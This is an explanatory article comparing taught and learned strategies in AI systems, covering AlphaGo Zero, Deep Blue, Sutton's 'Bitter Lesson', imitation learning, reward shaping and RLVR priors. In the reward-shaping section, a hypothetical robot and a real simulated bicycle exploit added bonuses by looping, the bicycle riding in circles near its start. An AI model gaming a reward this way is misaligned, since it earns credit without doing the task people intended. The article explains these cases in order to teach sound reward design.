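# Generalist and specialist AI systems, and whether teaching a strategy limits what a system can discover

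## What are a taught strategy, a specialist and a generalist?

People can supply all or part of the method an AI system uses to solve a task, and whatever they supply is a *taught strategy*. A *learned strategy* is one the system reaches by training on outcomes, which means trying things and keeping what worked. Most real systems mix the two.

Researchers have disagreed for decades about how much human knowledge to build into AI systems and how much to leave to search and learning. Sutton and Barto, in the *Introduction* to their textbook on learning by trial and error, recall that from the late 1960s many researchers thought intelligence consisted of a vast number of special-purpose tricks. These researchers called methods based on specific knowledge "strong" and called search and learning "weak". Few hold that view now, and Richard Sutton has since argued nearly the reverse in his essay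 "The Bitter Lesson", saying that built-in human knowledge helps at first but later hinders progress. A related dispute concerns *specialists*, systems built or tuned for one task or a narrow family of tasks, and *generalists*, single systems that handle many different kinds of task.

### Ways to teach a program Go

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The rules determine which moves are legal and who has won. They don't include advice on how to play well, so any such advice in a Go program comes from another source.

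People can write the advice as code. A group of stones survives if it encloses two separate empty points, which players call eyes, so filling in one's own eye is usually a blunder. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The paper says that earlier Go programs all had a rule against filling in one's own eye. A rule like this is *hand-coded*, meaning that people wrote it as an explicit instruction that training cannot remove.

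A designer can also guide a program less strictly by choosing its inputs. The raw input is just the position of the stones, but a designer who knows the game can also supply quantities computed from it, such as how many empty points border each group. These quantities, called *features*, don't dictate a move, but they reflect the designer's judgment about what matters.

Designers can teach a program much more with demonstrations. They collect records of games between strong players and train the program to predict the expert's move in each position. This trains the program's *policy*, the rule by which a system chooses its next action from what it observes. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function, and training adjusts its internal numbers (its parameters). Training a policy to reproduce the actions in a set of demonstrations is called *imitation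 learning*. The first published version of AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, began its training this way.

*Reinforcement learning* (RL) trains a system without examples. The system acts and receives a number called the *reward*, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. In Go the natural reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, which specifies only the goal. But a beginner may play for a very long time before it learns anything useful from winning, so designers are tempted to add a little reward along the way, say for each captured stone. This is called *reward shaping*, and it builds a strategy into the goal. If the reward for captures is large enough, the best policy under the new reward may be one that captures greedily and loses the game.

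Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this sort to the form of the added reward. In a safe form, each position *s* has a score Φ(*s*), every finished game has a score of zero, and each move from *s* to *s′* adds a reward of Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*). Over a whole game the intermediate scores cancel, so the added rewards total −Φ(start) whatever the program does and cannot change which policy is best. (If future reward is discounted by a factor γ per step, the added reward becomes γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*).) The added rewards can still change which policies training reaches and how quickly.

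People can also divide the task into fixed stages, such as playing the opening of a game from a book, the middle by calculation and the ending by exact counting. The program may play each stage excellently, but training within a stage cannot move the boundaries between stages. And people can prescribe a *test-time strategy*, a procedure that the finished program runs each time it has to act, such as looking a set number of moves ahead or producing several candidate answers and taking a vote. It works on top of whatever policy the program already has.

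### Learning without examples

A program that has no demonstrations and earns reward only at the end of the game still has to improve somehow. AlphaGo Zero's method was *self-play*, reinforcement learning in which a program learns a game by playing against itself. Its network started with random parameters. Given a board position, the network puts out a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before every training move the program runs a *search*, meaning that it tries out possible continuations in simulation, 1,600 of them, before committing to one. Within the simulations it picks the move *a* in position *s* with the highest value of

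Q(*s*,*a*) + *c* · P(*s*,*a*) · √(Σ N(*s*,*b*)) / (1 + N(*s*,*a*))

Q is the average evaluation of the positions that move *a* has led to so far, P is the probability the network gave that move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, the sum runs over all moves *b* from that position, and *c* is a constant. The second term is large for a move that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as the search tries the move more often. So the search relies mostly on the network's probabilities at first and gradually shifts to the evaluations it has gathered.

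When the game ends, the rules decide the winner. Training then pushes the network's move probabilities towards the search's visit counts, and its estimate of the winner towards the actual result. The updated network guides the next searches, making them somewhat better, and the cycle repeats.

This process would stall if the program played only the moves it currently rates highest, because it would never find out what was wrong with them. *Exploration* means trying actions that do not currently look best in order to find out whether they are. Silver and colleagues built it in by hand. They mixed random noise, with a weight of one quarter, into the network's probabilities for the move about to be played. For the first thirty moves of each game, they also drew moves in proportion to the search's visit counts instead of always taking the top one. Sutton and Barto observe that the pure forms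 of learning from labelled examples do not involve balancing exploration against using what already works. Each example comes with an answer labelled as right, so a learner that only imitates has no step at which it would notice that the answer was mediocre.

### Breadth and teaching are separate questions

A specialist system does not have to rely on human expertise. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), DeepMind's announcement of the program of that name, describes much of the AI of the time as specialist systems that draw on enormous amounts of human expertise and data. This was probably a fair description in 2017. But AlphaGo Zero was also a specialist, since it played only Go, and it learned without data from human games.

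How many kinds of task a system handles is a separate question from how much of its strategy people supplied. A widely used scale for breadth comes from Morris and colleagues, who define generality as "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold" (quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, 2025). In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) prefer five levels, the highest being a system that can do all human cognitive tasks. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they objected that Morris and colleagues had treated generality as binary, either narrow or general.

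Neither scale measures how much a system was taught. The adapted Morris table in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) places IBM's chess machine Deep Blue and DeepMind's AlphaGo in the same cell, for narrow systems at the level of the top one per cent of skilled adults. Both are narrow, but people wrote most of Deep Blue's chess judgement by hand, while AlphaGo's judgement of Go came largely from training. Four systems make the two questions easier to distinguish.

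| | People supplied most of the strategy | The system learned much of its strategy |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | Deep Blue | AlphaGo Zero |
| **Broad** | A language model inside a fixed workflow | A language model trained by RL on outcomes |

Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, judged a position by adding up values for about 8,000 patterns. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes the patterns for a rook on a file, a column of the board. Their values depended on whether pawns of either side stood on the file, what guarded its far end, how many rooks were there and how central it was. If the pawn blocking the file could capture an enemy pawn, the rook got about half the value of an open file. People created or tuned the large majority of the patterns and values by hand. Automated tools helped to flag patterns that might need more context and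 to adjust the values for pawns sheltering the king. Grandmasters also compiled an opening book of about 4,000 positions.

Deep Blue searched too, averaging over 100 million positions a second in the match. Michael Nielsen, who describes himself as an interested outsider to the field, calls it a hybrid of search and expert knowledge, which seems right, though people often remember it as a triumph of raw calculation because of that speed. Its designers put chess knowledge even into the search, making it look further along lines where one move forces the reply.

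AlphaGo Zero is equally narrow, but people taught it far less. AlphaGo Master, a sibling program, is one intermediate case. It used the same learning algorithm and the same kind of network as AlphaGo Zero, but its designers started it on human games and gave it handcrafted features. It was therefore taught much more than AlphaGo Zero, though both programs play only Go.

(Breadth of a *method* is something else again. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) presents AlphaZero, a more generic version of the AlphaGo Zero algorithm that also learned chess and the Japanese game shogi. The algorithm is general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so each resulting player was still a specialist.)

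The broad systems in the table are language models, neural networks that learn to predict text from enormous amounts of it and can then translate, write programs or answer questions about tax. A *base model* is a language model before any reinforcement learning. People can put a language model inside a procedure they have designed. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a 2024 guide by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, uses the word "workflow" for systems in which code written in advance decides what the model does when. In one of its examples, the model follows steps that people chose. It writes an outline, checks the outline against set criteria, and only then writes the document. The guide uses "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process and decides which tools to use.

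The remaining cell holds a language model trained with reinforcement learning on results, such as whether its final answer to a maths problem is correct or its code passes its tests, which a program can check. The model is rewarded for the result, not for the reasoning it writes on the way. Its strategy is only partly learned in the sense used here, because the base model had already absorbed many human solutions from text. If a company puts this model inside a fixed workflow, the combined system moves left in the table. The table classifies the whole system, including the *harness*, the software around a model that manages its prompts, memory and tools.

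The teaching axis is rough because there is no common unit for comparing 4,000 opening positions with a library of expert games. Comparisons between chess and language are even harder. The axis works best for systems that differ in one thing they were taught and little else.

### Three meanings of "novel"

Whether teaching limits discovery depends on what counts as a discovery, and people use "novel" in at least three senses. A strategy can be new to the system, new to people, or better than any previously known.

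Go has standard corner sequences, called *joseki*, which professionals worked out over a long time. AlphaGo Zero found several of them during self-play without having seen a human game, so they were new to the program but not to people. One was an invasion at a particular corner point, common in professional play. The program later preferred a variation of it that Silver and colleagues describe as previously unknown, which makes the variation new to people as well, or at least absent from the records.

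Newness to people is easy to achieve on its own, since a program that plays at random produces bad games that nobody has ever played. Showing that a move is "better than the best known" requires measuring it against the strongest alternative. The fact that a program favours the move is weak evidence, since the same program favoured a poor corner move earlier in its training. For a language model, even discovery in the most modest sense is hard to establish, because the training text is so large that a solution that looks original may have been in it.

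### What people always supply

Silver and colleagues qualify the phrase "without human knowledge" by listing the knowledge of Go that AlphaGo Zero did use. They count anything that someone would have to replace before the program could learn a different game. The program had a perfect copy of the rules, which let it simulate any line of play. Its designers chose its scoring method because ordinary human scoring is not well defined when a game stops before the territories are settled. The shape of its input matched the 19-by-19 grid. The designers also used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its meaning.

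None of these items specifies where the program should play, so by the definition above they are mostly not taught strategy. But the distinction isn't sharp. The network's architecture, borrowed from image recognition, applies the same local pattern detectors all over the board, which is a mild guess about what good play depends on. Looking ahead before moving is also a human idea about how to play, and people wrote the search procedure that does it. AlphaGo Zero therefore belongs near the learned end of the axis, but not at the very end.

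People always choose the goal, the architecture and the training environment. Sutton and Barto write that the knowledge a learner brings to a task influences what is useful or easy to learn. Go has an unusually clear goal, winning, and can be practised in a simulator that makes no errors. A robot learns in a simulator that gets friction slightly wrong, or on hardware that wears out. When a language model trains on outcomes, people choose the problems and write the program that marks the answers, and training cannot reward anything that program fails to check.

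## Why might a taught strategy keep a learner from a better one?

The best-known argument against building human knowledge into AI systems is Sutton's (2019) short essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton reviews 70 years of AI research and finds a recurring pattern. Researchers build what they know about a problem into their program, which helps at first and is satisfying to them. Later, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even hinder it. A breakthrough then comes from the opposite approach, which relies on search and learning and uses far more computation.

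Sutton mostly attributes this to the falling price of computation. Researchers usually work as if the amount available to them were fixed, in which case adding knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But the price has fallen exponentially for decades. Over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, much more computation becomes available, and the methods that can use it outperform the others. He adds that the two approaches compete for researchers' time and loyalty, and that programs full of special-purpose knowledge tend to be harder to scale up.

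His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In the 1970s DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used statistical models that contained less of this knowledge and did much more computation, and the statistical models won. In computer vision, early researchers wrote programs that looked for edges or simple solid shapes. Neural networks that learn what to look for have since replaced those programs.

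### Objections to the bitter lesson

Chess is a less clear example than the others. Sutton presents Deep Blue's 1997 victory as a win for massive search over methods based on human understanding of the game. But Nielsen calls Deep Blue a hybrid of search and expert knowledge, because many of its patterns came from experts' analysis of games its predecessors had lost. He also guesses, though he admits he has no evidence, that Deep Blue would have easily beaten a program using AlphaZero's method in 1997. If so, the designers were right to include expert knowledge. Sutton claims that general methods are "ultimately" the most effective, but Nielsen complains that this could mean in five years or in a hundred.

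The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton in *A Better Lesson*, about a week after Sutton's essay appeared. His main objection is that human knowledge has only moved to other parts of the process. Image-recognition networks, like AlphaGo Zero's network, use convolution, which applies the same pattern detectors at every position. People designed this in because an object can appear anywhere in the frame, and Brooks thinks that making a network learn it would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude. People also choose the architecture and the training regime, and they encode what they want the network to learn in millions of labels. Brooks calls it sleight of hand to describe the result as success without human input.

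He also objects to how much power and computation such methods need. When he wrote, the computers in a self-driving car drew about 2,500 watts, while a human brain needs about 20, and chips were improving more slowly than they used to. A method that outperforms others only with a huge amount of computation may be useless to a small robot or a university department.

Sutton had already acknowledged in his essay that modern vision networks use convolution and a few related assumptions. He and Brooks therefore agree on what is built into the networks but disagree about how much it matters. Sutton has a point, because the assumption that position doesn't matter is far weaker than a set of instructions for recognising a cat. But it is still human knowledge, and on Brooks's account it made the learning practical.

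The blog post *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) describes a later hybrid in chess, the program Stockfish, which overtook Leela, a program that had learned chess by playing, starting from little more than the rules. Stockfish had a very efficient human-engineered search, but its hand-coded judgement of positions held it back. Its developers replaced that judgement with a learned network hundreds of times smaller than Leela's, and Stockfish soon beat Leela. Sutton would predict the switch to learned judgement, but Stockfish also kept its engineered search. The post also observes that Sutton took his examples from fields where success is easy to measure, which is much less true of, say, running a company.

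### What Sutton says about language models

Language models are hard to place in this argument because they combine enormous amounts of computation and human knowledge. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Sutton and David Silver, one of the main developers of AlphaGo, argue that the human knowledge now limits these models. They say that programs such as AlphaZero could discover their own knowledge, but only in closed worlds with a clear reward. In their account, training on human text then made systems more general, but the field largely gave up that ability to discover. Silver and Sutton want to recover it by having systems act in the world and learn from what happens.

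"Welcome to the Era of Experience" gives a historical example. A system that learned to reason from human writing of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical event by spirits, and one that learned from the writing of 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. Moving from one theory to the next took experiments, and a system that only absorbed the writing of its day could not have run them.

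Silver and Sutton's evidence from mathematics only partly supports their argument. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started from about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written. It then generated around 100 million more by working with software that checks proofs. Silver and Sutton stress that most of its experience was its own, but it began with human examples, and these evidently didn't keep it from going beyond them.

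The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put much the same objection to Sutton later that year, in the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025). He suggested that human text gives a model reasonable ways to approach problems, so that it gets some answers right and training has something to reward. He asked why a model shouldn't start there and add experience afterwards. Sutton answered that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be bad, but that in practice it always has been. He speculated that people get locked into the approach. He also described the bitter lesson as an observation about one period of 70 years that needn't hold for the next 70. On this account, whether a given piece of teaching does harm depends on the case.

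The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports Sutton's more recent view, as of June 2026, that discovery takes three steps: producing variations, evaluating them and keeping the good ones. He argues that a system that only generates text cannot evaluate what it produces, so when it produces something new and good, the novelty "flickers away and is lost". Sutton credits AlphaProof and the programming assistant Claude Code with true discovery because they can test their results. Claude Code runs on a language model, so his objection is to any system that cannot test its results, not to language models as such.

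Sutton now has a commercial stake in the question. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reported in July that he had left the games developer John Carmack's company to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, the figure Brooks gave for the brain when arguing against Sutton. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast with the founders of the new company, Oak Lab, Sutton estimates that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, though it's not obvious how anyone would check that number.

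Sutton's history concerns research communities. A community can stall because its members are stubborn, which wouldn't show that teaching made a particular learner miss a better strategy. To show that, one has to look at how teaching enters the learner's training, whether through the program's structure, the examples, the reward or the starting policy. Each can do harm in a different way.

### Structures that leave out the best policy

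Hand-coded rules and fixed stages restrict a learner to a set of allowed policies, and training doesn't enlarge that set. The learner therefore can't earn a higher average reward than the best allowed policy does. That policy may be as good as any policy outside the set, but it may also be worse.

A design can exclude good policies without containing any rule that looks restrictive. Suppose a game program scores a position by adding points for two advantages, A and B, and training can set those points to any values. Each advantage is useful alone, but the two obstruct each other, so a position with exactly one is better than a position with both or neither. The program can't learn this because, whatever the points are, the score for A alone plus the score for B alone equals the score for both plus the score for neither, so the two good positions can never both outscore the two bad ones. A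 designer can fix this by adding a pattern for the combination. Deep Blue's team did something like this when they made the value of a rook depend on the pawns in front of it. But someone has to notice the problem first, because the program can't add the pattern itself.

A restriction does no harm if the best policy satisfies it. A reader commenting under Brooks's reply described the aim as encoding knowledge so that it constrains incorrect solutions but not correct ones. Exact symmetries do this. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer as saying that some problems in lattice field theory, a way of calculating the behaviour of particles on a grid, are almost hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become workable once people build in the symmetries. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind suggested in reply that the bitter lesson applies more where human knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically.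 This seems a better way to judge when the lesson applies than the amount of knowledge built in. A symmetry of the laws of physics is a fact about the problem, while "never fill in your own eye" is advice about what to do and can have exceptions that its author didn't think of.

A restriction that excludes the best policy can still help for a while, because a smaller set of policies is quicker to search. An example with invented numbers shows how this produces Sutton's pattern. With *n* as the amount of computation, the restricted learner scores 70 − 40/*n*, so it learns quickly but can never pass 70, while the unrestricted learner scores 90 − 400/*n*, so it learns slowly but can approach 90.

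- With 10 units of computation, the restricted learner scores 66 and the unrestricted one 50.
- With 18 units, they are level at about 68.
- With 100 units, the restricted learner scores just under 70 and the unrestricted one 86.

A researcher with 10 units would be right to choose the restriction, but keeping it would be a mistake if the researcher had 100 units a few years later. The better approach therefore depends on how many units are available. The same numbers fit Nielsen's guess about 1997.

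When a system's score levels off, the people building it can't tell why from the score alone. A score stuck just under 70 could mean that the task is nearly solved, that training needs adjusting, or that the system's built-in structure is preventing further improvement. The only way to tell is to loosen that structure and use more computation, and the loosened version will look worse for some time.

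### Imitation rewards resemblance

Ordinary imitation learning trains a policy to give higher probability to the demonstrator's actions. Training maximizes the average logarithm of that probability across the examples, regardless of whether the actions worked.

Suppose people can reach a destination by two routes. They take route A 90 per cent of the time and route B 10 per cent. Route A succeeds on 60 per cent of trips and route B on 90 per cent, but the travellers haven't noticed. The imitation score is highest when the policy copies their proportions exactly, which gives a success rate of

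0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.63

A policy with the proportions reversed would succeed 87 per cent of the time, but its average loss (the score with the sign flipped, so lower is better) would be about 2.08, against 0.33 for the perfect copy. If a learner arrived at the better policy, further imitation would move it back towards the worse one. If there is a route C that always works but that nobody has taken, any probability the policy gives it makes the score worse.

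An imitator can still outperform the people it copies. If experts usually choose well and make different mistakes, a program that always takes their most common action avoids those mistakes. This works only if the most common action is a good one. In the example above, the program would always take route A, which succeeds 60 per cent of the time, slightly less often than copying the experts' mix of routes.

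Designers can also discard the failed trips and imitate only the successful ones. Of every 100 trips, 54 succeed by route A and 9 succeed by route B, so B's share rises from 10 per cent to about 14 and the success rate rises to about 64 per cent. The gain is small, but the training now depends on which trips succeed. If the new policy makes its own trips and the designers filter those in turn, B's share keeps growing, and the procedure becomes a simple form of reinforcement learning.

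Sutton's objection to language models is similar. He told Patel that they learn from examples of what a person did in a situation, with the implication that they should do the same. In his view, no answer is right or wrong for a system without a goal, so it can't find out that its teachers were wrong. This objection applies well to a base model, but less well to one that developers have also trained on problems with checkable answers. Sutton acknowledged in the same interview that a system doing mathematics can have the goal of finding a proof.

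Patel defended imitation with an argument from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Hunting a seal in the Arctic and preparing the meat safely takes so many steps that no one could reason them all out. Each generation copies its elders, makes small changes and passes on the result. Sutton accepted this account, though he considered imitation a small addition to basic trial and error. On either view, copying preserves the method but improving it takes trial and error, so a hunter who only copied, even perfectly, would do no better than the previous generation.

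### Rewards for intermediate steps

When a shaped reward gives a bad policy the highest total reward, more training makes the learner follow that policy more reliably. In Go, for example, a large bonus for captures might have this effect.

Suppose a robot starts three steps from a delivery point and earns a reward of 10 for arriving, which ends the task. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by a discount factor γ = 0.99, so going straight there is worth 0.99² × 10, or about 9.8. The designer worries that the robot will take too long to find the delivery point by chance and adds a bonus of 1 for every step towards it. Steps away from it carry no penalty.

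With the bonus, going straight there is worth about 12.8. But the robot can also step forward, step back, step forward again and carry on for ever. It then collects the bonus every second step, and the total is

1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50.3

The best policy under the new reward never delivers anything. In their paper on reward transformations, Ng, Harada and Russell describe a real case in which a system riding a simulated bicycle earned reward for progress towards a goal and learned to ride in small circles near the start.

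The safe form of added reward in the same paper charges for lost progress by the same measure that pays for gains. With discounting, and with Φ for the score of each state (its *potential*), it is

F(*s*,*s′*) = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

For the robot, a natural potential is minus the distance to the delivery point, so the potential starts at −3 and reaches 0 on arrival. A step forward from distance 3 to distance 2 now earns 0.99 × (−2) + 3 = 1.02, and the step back earns 0.99 × (−3) + 2 = −0.97. Going back and forth forever collects a discounted total of 3. Going straight to the delivery point also collects 3 in added reward, plus the 10 for arriving, which discounting reduces to 9.8. The direct route therefore earns 12.8 in total, and its lead of 9.8 is the same as it was without the added reward.

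As in the undiscounted case, the intermediate potentials cancel and every policy gains the same amount, here 3. On a route that never ends, this holds as long as the potentials stay within fixed limits. Ng and his co-authors also proved that any added reward without this form changes which policy is best in at least one task. A designer who knows nothing else about the task therefore needs to use this form to be sure that the added reward won't change which policy is best.

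Even an added reward that leaves the best policy unchanged can slow learning. If a wall stands between the robot and the delivery point, a potential based on straight-line distance rewards the robot for pressing up against the wall and penalizes it for starting the long way round, which is still the best route. A learner that gives little weight to later rewards may take much longer to discover that route than one with no added reward.

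A learner can also work out its own intermediate rewards. When Patel asked how a system could learn from a reward that arrives once in ten years, such as the sale of a start-up, Sutton used chess as an example. The learner keeps an estimate of how likely it is to win. If it captures a piece and the estimate goes up, the rise immediately reinforces the capture. The estimate resembles a potential, except that it comes from the results of games. If captures of a certain kind tend to lead to losses, the estimate after them falls and they are no longer reinforced, whereas a designer's fixed bonus for captures stays until someone removes it.

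Silver and Sutton apply a related argument to human ratings. Developers often train language models on people's judgements of which answer is better, and the raters usually judge before anyone has acted on the answer. Silver and Sutton say that training on such judgements usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the system can't learn a strategy that the rater undervalues. They contrast an expert judging a cake recipe with a person who eats the cake and reports whether it was good. The eater's report is also human feedback, but it is based on the result of following the recipe.

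The ceiling set by human raters is what they can recognise, which is often well above what they could produce themselves. Someone who could never have found a short proof may be able to see that it is correct. The argument that this ceiling limits discovery is strongest for strategies that look wrong to an expert until they succeed. Rewards from the environment have their own difficulty, since someone must decide which measurements to use. Silver and Sutton suggest letting a network combine signals such as heart rate and hours of sleep according to the user's goal, and adjusting the network when the user is dissatisfied, so the reward still depends on human judgement at a higher level.

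### A strong starting preference

A learner may have no forbidden policies, a reward that measures success, and still take a very long time to leave the strategy it was taught. Silver and Sutton mention in passing that strong priors from human data reduced the reliance on exploration. (A prior, in this sense, is the set of probabilities a learner starts with.) Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, gives a formula that makes it possible to calculate the effect. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is training on answers that a program can check. Liu treats a model as choosing among a fixed list of strategies and shows that, under an idealised update, the probability of strategy *j* becomes

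w_j ∝ w0_j · exp(τ · f_j)

Here w0_j is the strategy's starting probability, f_j is its success rate and τ is the amount of training. The symbol ∝ means that each value is divided by the total so that the probabilities add up to one. Training multiplies each strategy's probability by a factor that depends on its success rate, so the probability at any time reflects both how well the strategy works and how probable it was at the start.

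Suppose people have taught a model a strategy that succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and it starts with probability 0.999. An alternative succeeds 90 per cent of the time and starts at 0.001. The odds in favour of the taught strategy begin at 999 to 1 and shrink by a factor of exp(0.3τ), because the success rates differ by 0.3. The two draw level when exp(0.3τ) = 999, which gives

τ = ln(999) / 0.3 ≈ 23

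From an even start, the better strategy leads as soon as training begins.

| Training (τ) | Share of the better strategy, starting at 0.001 | Average success from that start | Share of the better strategy, starting at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.606 | 0.953 |
| 15 | 0.083 | 0.625 | 0.989 |
| 23 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.999 |
| 30 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.9999 |

The taught model's success rate rose only from 60.0 to 60.6 per cent by τ = 10, so someone who stopped there might reasonably have concluded that it had converged. Most of the improvement came between τ = 15 and τ = 30.

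The delay grows only with the logarithm of the head start. If the alternative began at one in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, the crossing would move from about 23 to about 31. So in this idealised setting, a strong preference delays the learner but doesn't cap what it can reach, unless the alternative starts at exactly zero. Multiplying zero by any factor leaves it at zero, so the alternative would never appear. Liu's theorem assumes that every strategy starts above zero, so it doesn't cover this case, but the result follows directly from the formula.

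Real training often makes the better strategy harder to reach, because many recipes penalise a model for drifting from its starting point, partly to keep it from losing other abilities. If the penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of drift, then the policy with the highest reward after the penalty is the one the formula gives at τ = 1/β. More training brings the model closer to that policy but not past it. In the worked case, if β is above about 0.043, the worse strategy stays more probable than the better one however long training continues.

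The formula also describes the average over unlimited attempts, whereas a real learner can only reinforce what it tries. A strategy with probability 0.001 has about a 37 per cent chance of never appearing in 1,000 attempts. If the probability is one in a billion, the formula puts the crossing at a manageable τ of about 69, but the learner would need around a billion attempts to see the strategy once, so the probability is zero for practical purposes. Liu reports that GRPO, a common method for training language models, stays close to the idealised update, though this result comes from calculations on the model rather than from training a language model. His theorem about repeated attempts also builds on this formula.

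Deliberate exploration, like the noise in AlphaGo Zero's training, helps at least with short strategies. If the learner in the worked case chose between the two strategies at random, with equal odds, on a quarter of its attempts, it would try the alternative on about 13 per cent of all attempts instead of 0.1 per cent. The figure would be nearly as high if the learner's initial chance of trying the alternative were zero. But a strategy usually consists of many actions in the right order. If it takes 20 unfamiliar choices in a row, and noise gets each one right half the time, the whole sequence comes up about once in a million attempts.

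That last calculation also favours teaching, which gives some numerical support to Patel's side of his argument with Sutton. Suppose a learner is equally likely to try each of a million strategies, and only one ever works, succeeding 60 per cent of the time like the taught strategy above. The formula gives τ = ln(1,000,000) / 0.6, again about 23, before the learner uses the working strategy half the time, and it would typically need hundreds of thousands of attempts or more to earn its first reward. A demonstration could have supplied the strategy at the start. With these numbers, teaching the mediocre strategy saves about as much idealised training as the learner later needs to move away from it.

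## What happened when game programs stopped learning from people?

The closest thing to an experiment on human teaching comes from Go. DeepMind built several versions of AlphaGo with different amounts of human input and played them against each other, and the version that had seen no human games won. The versions also differed in other ways, some of them large, so the result doesn't settle whether human teaching limits what a system can discover, though people often assume it does.

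### From human games to self-play

The first AlphaGo began by imitating people. DeepMind trained a network to predict the human player's move in 30 million positions from KGS, an online Go server. According to McAllester's university lecture slides, *AlphaGo* (2017), the network predicted 57.0 per cent of moves correctly in positions it had not seen, compared with 44.4 per cent for the best earlier work. It still reached 55.7 per cent when it used only the board and the recent moves, without the features that people had designed.

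In the next stage, reinforcement learning, a copy of the network played against earlier versions of itself, and training made the moves that led to wins more likely. The aim changed from playing like people to beating an opponent. DeepMind then used the improved player's games against itself to train another network to predict the winner from any position. During a match, AlphaGo's search used a move-predicting network to choose which moves to examine. It judged the resulting positions with the winner-predicting network and with *rollouts*, which are fast simulated games played to the end.

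This program beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. A larger version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Lee's winner-predicting network on games that the full program, including its search, had played against itself, and repeated this process several times. Silver and colleagues describe this as a first step towards AlphaGo Zero.

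David Silver, answering questions from the public online when the AlphaGo Zero paper appeared, said the team's first attempts at learning entirely from self-play, without human games, were quite unstable. A program that trains only against itself can learn to exploit a quirk of its current opponent, forget how to beat earlier ones and cycle through the same strategies.

Search seems to have fixed this. Suppose that early in a game the network gives a move a probability of 5 per cent, but the search finds that it leads to good positions and spends 640 of its 1,600 simulations on it. The training target for that move is then 40 per cent. The network is thus trained to match the stronger play it produces when it can look ahead. Silver thought this was much more stable than adjusting the network a little after each win or loss, which can undo earlier improvements.

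As a safeguard, DeepMind also had the newest network play 400 games against the best one so far after every 1,000 training steps. If the new network won more than 55 per cent of them, it replaced the old one in generating self-play games. This test can't have been essential, since AlphaZero later did without it.

Silver also described a problem from before the Lee Sedol match. AlphaGo would sometimes misjudge a position and keep misjudging it for many moves, which the team called "delusions". He said the team was always tempted to fix these by adding knowledge of Go, but finally got rid of them by using less knowledge and more reinforcement learning. This is one developer's recollection, not a published experiment, though it matches Sutton's account of how researchers are tempted to build in knowledge.

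### Imitation alone against self-play

To compare the two kinds of learning directly, Silver and colleagues trained a second network on human games from KGS, using the same architecture as AlphaGo Zero. They used almost the same training formula, but the target was the move the person played instead of the search's visit counts. They also gave the prediction of the winner a hundredth of its usual weight, because a network trained on a fixed set of games tends to memorise who won them.

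The human-trained player was stronger at first because AlphaGo Zero began by playing at random, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours of training. After three days, the human-trained network was the weaker player but was still better at predicting professionals' moves. It predicted the move correctly in 54.3 per cent of positions, compared with 49.0 per cent for AlphaGo Zero.

(Silver and colleagues also write that the human-trained network was better at predicting who would win professional games. Their own table of errors shows the opposite, with a mean squared error of 0.207 for the human-trained network and 0.177 for the self-taught one.)

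This comparison is between imitation alone and self-play. The human-trained network was never trained further through self-play, so its defeat can't show that human games are a bad starting point for reinforcement learning. Most of the games it learned from were also played by amateurs. AlphaGo Zero generated 4.9 million games in those three days. At around 200 moves a game, that is close to a billion positions, some thirty times as many as the first AlphaGo had from the same server. The result does support the narrower point that a network can get better at imitating players without getting better at winning, and that imitation can't improve it further once the examples run out.

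### The 100–0 match

AlphaGo Zero's most famous result is weaker evidence about the effect of human data than it looks. After 36 hours of training, it surpassed AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours, it played the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, under the conditions of the Seoul match, and won all 100 games. It ran on four of Google's specialised AI chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

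But AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. It replaced AlphaGo Lee's two separate networks, which had an older design, with a single network built from *residual* blocks. Each block adds a correction to its input, which makes very deep networks easier to train. Silver and colleagues measured the effect of these changes by training four networks, one for each combination of old and new, on the same set of self-play games. The residual design added over 600 points of Elo, the rating scale used in chess and Go, and merging the two networks added around 600 more.

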